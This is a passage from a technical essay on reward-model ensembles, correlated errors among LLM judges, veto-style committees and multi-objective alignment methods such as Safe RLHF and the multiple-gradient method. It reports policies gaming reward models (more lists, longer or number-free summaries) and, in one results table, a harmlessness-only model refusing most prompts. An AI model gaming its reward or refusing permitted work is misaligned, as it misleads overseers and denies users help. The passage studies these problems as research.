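Pretraining five networks takes far more compute than fine-tuning one network five times, so much of the later work has made the members share more of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers on a single network and trained a policy on their combined score. The results were similar to those of three separate models, and the shared network needed one pass over the data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to save compute, such as averaging the parameters of several models into one.

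These savings are attractive if the alternative is a fine-tuning ensemble, whose members already share most of what they have learned. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that diversity from pretraining gave the most protection, and a single network with several output layers lacks that diversity.

Ensembles remain the main way to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), although some researchers instead train one model to estimate its own uncertainty. The worst-case rule has also spread to methods without separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on parts of the data, computes the reward each policy implies, and uses the lowest.

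### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also found flaws that remained in policies trained with pretraining ensembles. In conversation, about half of the policy's answers contained lists after training, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the preference data. People had preferred the answers with lists no more often than they rejected them. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the originals. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made errors easier to avoid.

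All the members rewarded these habits, so giving each member a veto would not have stopped them. Members trained on the same preferences learn the same associations, such as that slightly longer summaries are better. These associations are roughly right for answers like those in the training data, but optimization moves the policy far from that data, where every member extrapolates them in the same way. Disagreement between members is therefore a poor warning on answers far from anything they have seen, though it is a good one near the boundary between good and bad answers.

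Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in mathematical form. In the simplest case, each member's error is the sum of a part common to all members and a part of its own, and these parts are independent. If *J* members all have own errors of the same variance, the variance of the error in their average score is

Var(common error) + Var(own error)/*J*.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. Disagreement among members depends only on their individual errors, so it gives no information about the common error. Afrin and Shihab proved that the members' scores alone do not determine the common error. If every member scores an answer one point above the reference, the answer may be one point better with no common error, or one point worse with a common error of two points. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a program that checks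 the answers to maths problems.

They also ran a small test in which five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, and choosing the one with the highest minimum score did so 10.8% of the time, against 7.5% for the best single model. None of the six rules they tried was reliably better than the average. The policy that wrote the answers was very weak, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could not have revealed small differences.

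Most of the recent measurements of shared errors concern LLM judges, general-purpose language models that developers ask to evaluate answers. Three studies report how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online products, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

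| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of judges grows, so at a correlation of 0.39 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. This number describes the variance of the average vote, not how often a unanimous panel is wrong. In Kohli's counts, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Up to 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts could therefore have been mistaken.

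Varying the judges has limited benefit because their errors remain correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness in ensembles that vary only the fine-tuning seed. Using models from different families reduced the correlation in *SynthAVE* from 0.53 to 0.34. But among the most capable models, judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 for three Gemini models.

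Capable judges shared few errors with weak ones, so adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the enlarged panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Such weak members would do more harm in a committee with vetoes, because each could block a good answer by itself.

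### What a stricter committee costs

Suppose each of five reward models correctly ranks an answer against the reference 70% of the time, about as often as the larger models of Eisenstein and colleagues did with pairs of summaries. If their errors are independent, all five approve a better answer 17% of the time and a worse one 0.24% of the time. The committee is rarely wrong when it accepts an answer, but it rejects five out of six improvements. If the five always make the same errors, the committee accepts 70% of the better answers and 30% of the worse ones, as a single model would. Shared errors therefore make the committee reject fewer improvements but also accept more of the worse answers. Real ensembles lie between these extremes.

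*A²Search* (2025) measures this trade-off. Four commercial language models checked about 209,000 question-answering records. The paper reports how many records remained when one, two, three or all four models had to label a record as supported, and how often people agreed with the label.

| Approvals required | Records accepted | Share of all records | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 27.3% | 64% |
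| 2 | 36,096 | 17.3% | 79% |
| 3 | 19,529 | 9.4% | 96% |
| 4 | 9,655 | 4.6% | 99% |

If the rates of agreement hold for all accepted records, requiring four approvals instead of three would remove about 700 bad records and 9,200 good ones. The researchers required only three. The better threshold depends on the use. A developer collecting training data can spare good examples if there are plenty, but may prefer a few errors to a data set half the size. Someone deciding whether an agent may delete files might well want all four approvals.

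*CUARewardBench* (2025) judges agents that operate a computer through its screen, using a panel that combines different prompts and requires a unanimous vote. The panel was right about 89.8% of the runs it called successful and 93.3% of those it called failures. This was more reliable than single judges or majority voting. The human annotations covered only 272 runs, so these figures are less certain than they look.

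*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) makes abstention the committee's default. Its method picks one of several language models at random, samples an answer from it, and computes the probability each model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects every answer in a fixed number of attempts, it returns nothing.

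Suppose two of three models would give an answer with probability 0.3 and the third would never give it. If *s* is 1, the method never accepts the answer, so the third model has a veto. If *s* is 2, the method accepts the answer three times in four, and if *s* is 3, it accepts every answer. A developer can lower *s* or allow fewer attempts to get safer answers, with more abstentions. But if all three models would give a harmful answer with probability 0.3, the method accepts it every time, whatever *s* is.

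Abstaining is safe only where having no answer does little harm. If the committee instead falls back on a reference answer, its strictness depends on the quality of that answer, much as the committee's final pizza depended on the one it started with. All the models may approve a mediocre answer if the reference is poor, and they may approve almost nothing if it is excellent. The same is true of methods that test changes to a whole policy instead of single answers.

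## 2012 to 2026: training that must not worsen any objective

Developers can also build the veto into training, so that no change to the model may lower its score on any objective. An objective is anything developers can score during training, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and it takes the place of a subagent. The default is the current model or a reference policy.

### The shortest combination of gradients

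Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small step raises that objective fastest. Multiplying a step in any other direction by the gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives how fast that step raises the objective.

Suppose a model has two parameters and two objectives, with gradients (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Adding the gradients gives (−1, 1). A step in that direction raises the second objective at rate 3 but lowers the first at rate 1, so a committee that requires unanimity would reject it.

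*Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) showed how to find a direction that helps every objective. The method moves along the shortest vector in the gradients' convex hull, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With weights *a* and 1 − *a*, the average in the example is (3*a* − 2, 1 − *a*). It is shortest when *a* is 0.7, which gives (0.1, 0.3). That step raises the first objective at rate 0.1 and the second at −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1.

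This works because the shortest vector is the point of the hull closest to zero. The whole hull therefore lies on or beyond the line that passes through the vector's tip and is perpendicular to the vector. Each gradient extends at least as far in the vector's direction as the vector itself, so each objective improves at a rate of at least the vector's squared length, here 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1.

The method stops when the shortest vector has length zero, which means some weighted sum of the gradients is zero. No small step can then raise every objective, because the gains, weighted the same way, also sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. Désidéri proved that the method converges to such a point, called Pareto-stationary.

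A Pareto-stationary point can still be worse on every objective than some other point. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that every undominated point is stationary but not every stationary point is undominated. An objective at a small local peak has a gradient of zero, so it blocks every step, even if a distant setting would be better on all objectives. The pizza committee compares whole options, so it would accept the distant setting.

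Where training stops also depends on where it starts. Suppose a cook is adjusting the chilli on John and David's pizza. John's ideal is one spoonful and David's is two, and each man's loss is the square of the distance from his ideal. If the cook starts with none, both want more until the amount reaches one spoonful, where John objects. If the cook starts with three, both want less until it reaches two, where David objects. If the cook starts with 1.3, the amount never changes, because John objects to any increase and David to any decrease.

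Sener and Koltun applied the multiple-gradient method to neural networks that learn several tasks at once. Computing a separate gradient for every task is slow, so they used gradients with respect to the network's shared internal representation, which need only one pass. This cut the training time for a 40-task problem from 430 hours to 16. In one experiment, a network read two overlapping handwritten digits. Training on an equally weighted sum of the two losses gave accuracies of 96.46% and 94.99%, while the multiple-gradient method gave 97.26% and 95.90%, as good as two separate networks. Those two tasks conflict mainly because they share the network's limited capacity, so a setting that suits both exists, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict over the answer itself.

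### Constraints and their multipliers

In constrained training, one objective is to be as high as possible and the others only have to reach a set level. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this to language models. Its developers collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, and trained a reward model *r* on the first and a cost model *c* on the second. They then maximized the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold *d*. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, they turned the limit into a penalty and trained the policy on

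E[*r* − λ(*c* − *d*)].

λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily training penalizes harm. Training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, λ rises when the measured average cost is above zero and falls when it is below.

Suppose that only three policies are possible and the threshold is zero.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Cost | Score at price λ |
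|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | −2 | 2 + 2λ |
| Balanced | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bold | 6 | 2 | 6 − 2λ |

With a penalty weight of zero, the bold policy scores highest. Its cost is over the limit, so the weight rises, and above 0.5 the balanced policy overtakes it. The cautious policy would score highest only if the weight rose above 1.5.

A limit on the average harm score lets a model give some very harmful answers if enough others are very safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and tries to supply one. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. The 2026 paper's own method applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm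 while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints with several rewards to prevent over-optimization, the rise and fall in quality that ensembles are also meant to prevent. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. Developers first train policies with no KL penalty and find the proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall. They then train a policy to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the starting policy. Once a reward reaches its target, training no longer pushes it higher, but finding the target requires gold scores, which are outside evidence.

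Constrained training only keeps a loss within a fixed limit, so an objective that starts well inside its limit can get worse. A veto would block any change that makes the objective worse than it is now. If the cook has to keep John's loss at or below 0.04 and otherwise please David, the result is 1.2 spoonfuls from any starting amount.

### Beating a reference on every objective

A third approach compares a whole new policy with a reference policy. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) deals with agents that must learn from records of the reference policy's behaviour, without trying anything new. Many worlds are plausible given those records. The most cautious goal would be to find the policy that improves most on the reference in the worst plausible world, and to keep the reference if no policy improves on it in all of them. This is Bewley's inertia, with plausible worlds in place of probability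 distributions. Finding that policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case.

SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) searches for the best policy in the single world that most closely fits the records, but changes the reference policy only where the records support a good estimate. If the reference policy took an action 400 times, the standard error of its success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. After four attempts, the standard error could be 25 points, so an apparent gain of ten points would be weak evidence of a real improvement.

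For each objective, the new policy must satisfy a separate condition on its expected gain over the reference. The paper reports that having several conditions hardly weakens the guarantees. As a rough calculation, to keep the total chance of error at 5% with ten objectives, one can allow 0.5% for each, which widens the margins of error by only about 27% under a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality).

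Requiring that nobody end up worse off than at a fixed reference is looser than allowing a veto on every step. A reference pizza with no chilli gives John a loss of 1 and David a loss of 4, and any amount of chilli up to two spoonfuls leaves neither worse off. The table assumes that the cook then picks the amount with the smallest total loss.

| Method | Start at 0 | Start at 1.3 | Start at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
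| Shortest combination of gradients | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Best for David, with John's loss at most 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Smallest total loss, neither man worse off than at the start | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Starting from 0, the gradient method never gets past one spoonful, because John compares each step with the previous one. He would accept 1.5 spoonfuls if he compared it with the original pizza.

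### Language models with several objectives

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied the multiple-gradient method to the language model Mistral-7B. They proved that the plain method raises the objectives it balances at equal rates, like the two rates of 0.1 above, which limits an objective with more room to improve. Their main version therefore divides each gradient by its length first. In the example, the second gradient is 2.24 times as long as the first, so the second objective improves 2.24 times as fast. Multiplying all of one objective's scores by ten also no longer changes the update direction.

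These are their results on a set of safety-related prompts.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Plain multiple-gradient method | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| With rescaled gradients | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

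Training on either objective alone made the other much worse. The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. Both multiple-gradient methods improved average helpfulness and average harmlessness, while Safe RLHF improved helpfulness but barely changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the safety limit, so the multiplier fell quickly. If so, this result is expected, because the constraint requires only enough harmlessness to meet the limit.

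The same models scored the answers in training and in this test, so some of the gains may come from over-optimization, although the rescaled method also beat Safe RLHF in GPT-4o's ratings. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the weights from the gradients of the network's last layer only, so the guarantee that no objective gets worse doesn't strictly cover the rest of the network.

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, apply a veto to every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. For each objective, they calculate the token's advantage, which measures how much better it is than expected. The method sets negative advantages to zero and uses the smallest result, so a token gets no reinforcement if its advantage is negative for any objective. They tested models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly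 with response length as one of the objectives. When they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for humour and length, a weighted sum raised length but did little for humour, while their method raised both. They report these results mainly as training curves.

A veto on such small decisions rules out package deals. Suppose one token has advantages of 1 for helpfulness and −0.2 for harmlessness, and another has the reverse. The method reinforces neither, although making both more likely would give each objective a net gain of 0.8. The ordinary multiple-gradient method sums each objective's gains over all tokens before computing a common direction, so it can reinforce both. John and David's contract relied on the same kind of exchange.

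*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that strict rules against harming any objective make training stall too early. Its method gives less weight to harm to one objective when the others gain enough. Suppose a token has advantages of 0.1 for helpfulness and −0.3 for harmlessness. With equal weights, these average −0.1. At a temperature setting of 0.05, the method counts only 24% of the −0.3, so the average rises to about +0.014 and training makes the token more likely.

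They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the judge. The method scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, against 5.18 and 8.87 for the method of Li and colleagues, so on average the leniency did not worsen either objective. But results varied irregularly with the temperature. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the combined score was 2.72 at 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1, which suggests that chance differences between training runs are large.

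Their test for a stalled model is also doubtful. It measures how much the other objectives could gain if one of them lost a little. Where the weighted gradients cancel, that gain is the objective's weight times the length of its gradient. At 1.5 spoonfuls of chilli with equal weights, the gain is 0.5, although no other amount of chilli is better for both men. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that is stuck from one that has reached a real trade-off. Developers who want harmlessness to work as a veto would also have little use for a rule that lets the other objectives override it.

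Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, soften the veto differently. Their method averages the objectives' gradients using weights the user chooses, then adds a correction that favours the objective doing worst. They limit the correction's length to a fraction of the average's, and set that fraction at 0.4 for two model families. In the two-parameter example with equal weights, the average is (−0.5, 0.5), which harms the first objective at rate 0.5. With the 0.4 limit, the correction reduces that rate only to about 0.22.

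They trained on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and brevity as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the summary that won on quality lost on brevity. On Llama 3.1 8B with a weight of 0.8 on quality, their method and two rival methods improved quality, but only theirs also improved brevity. The safety results were more mixed. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 preferred their models' answers to a rival's in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival.

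### Gaps in training and gaps in the trained agent

Chen and colleagues proved that wherever their training converges, the gradient of the user's weighted sum of losses is zero. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives a similar proof for equal weights. Correcting for conflicts between gradients can change which of these points training reaches, but training on the weighted sum alone also converges to points where that gradient is zero.

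The multiple-gradient method also stops only where some set of weights makes the gradients cancel. If each objective is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies above the graph, such a point maximizes the sum with those weights. The cook who never moves from 1.3 spoonfuls is maximizing a sum that gives John's taste a weight of 0.7 and David's a weight of 0.3. The same holds for a constrained optimum, with the multiplier as the weight. Minimizing David's loss plus four times John's gives exactly 1.2 spoonfuls, so the limit on John's loss has a multiplier of 4. In both cases, one maximizer with fixed weights would choose the same result, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the weights come from the starting point or the limit, so nobody had to decide how to weigh John's taste against David's.

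Without convexity, the best policy within a limit may not maximize any weighted sum of the objectives. If the balanced policy in the earlier table had a helpfulness of only 3, the bold policy would have the highest weighted sum whenever the weight on cost was below 1, and the cautious policy would whenever it was above 1. The balanced policy would never have the highest sum, though it is the best single policy within the limit. Choosing between the other two at random, with equal odds, gives an average helpfulness of 4 and an average cost of 0. This mixture maximizes the weighted sum when the weight on cost is 1, but it meets the safety limit only on average, because it follows the bold policy half the time.

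A language model already randomizes, since it gives each possible answer some probability. Average reward and average cost are linear in those probabilities, and the usual KL penalty is convex, so the problem is convex in the policy, though not in the network's parameters. If the network is flexible enough and training finds the optimum, Safe RLHF produces a policy that also maximizes reward minus λ times cost minus the KL penalty.

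The vetoes and limits are features of the training process. A process that won't change a recipe from 1.3 spoonfuls of chilli to 1.2 or 1.4 has a preferential gap between those recipes, but the finished recipe has a single amount of chilli. Whether a trained agent has such gaps depends on its own choices, and how its developers chose among possible agents doesn't settle that.

### What a test would measure

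The optimal policy under a KL penalty with weight β gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^((*r* − λ*c*)/β).

Suppose *X* is a more helpful answer to some prompt and *Y* a safer one, and the policy gives them equal probability. Let *X+* be a version of *X* with 3β more reward, the same cost and the same reference probability. The odds of *X+* against *X* are then e³, or about 20 to 1, so the policy picks *X+* over *X* 95% of the time. Since *X* and *Y* are equally likely, it also picks *X+* over *Y* 95% of the time.

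An agent with a gap between *X* and *Y* could still choose *Y* half the time when the alternative is *X+*, as in the ice-cream test for gaps. The test must also compare *X+* with *X*, because a model that fails to detect the improvement would choose evenly between *X+* and *Y* too. With 100 repetitions of each choice, the standard error is at most five percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 95% from 50%.

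Testing larger improvements would show whether a gap is local or global. A further test could make one option the default and offer improved versions of the other, because a committee with vetoes can keep refusing even when the improvement is large enough to overcome a maximizer's dislike of switching.

Researchers could train one copy of a model with a weighted sum, one with a multiplier and one with the multiple-gradient method, then run these tests on each. The formula predicts no gap for the first two if training reaches the optimum. It gives no prediction for the third, which can stop far from any optimum.

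The experiments of 2025 and 2026 measured average scores, win rates and Pareto frontiers. Researchers draw a frontier by training a separate model for each weighting of the objectives and plotting the results. The frontier shows the trade-offs a developer can choose from, but every model on it could have complete preferences.
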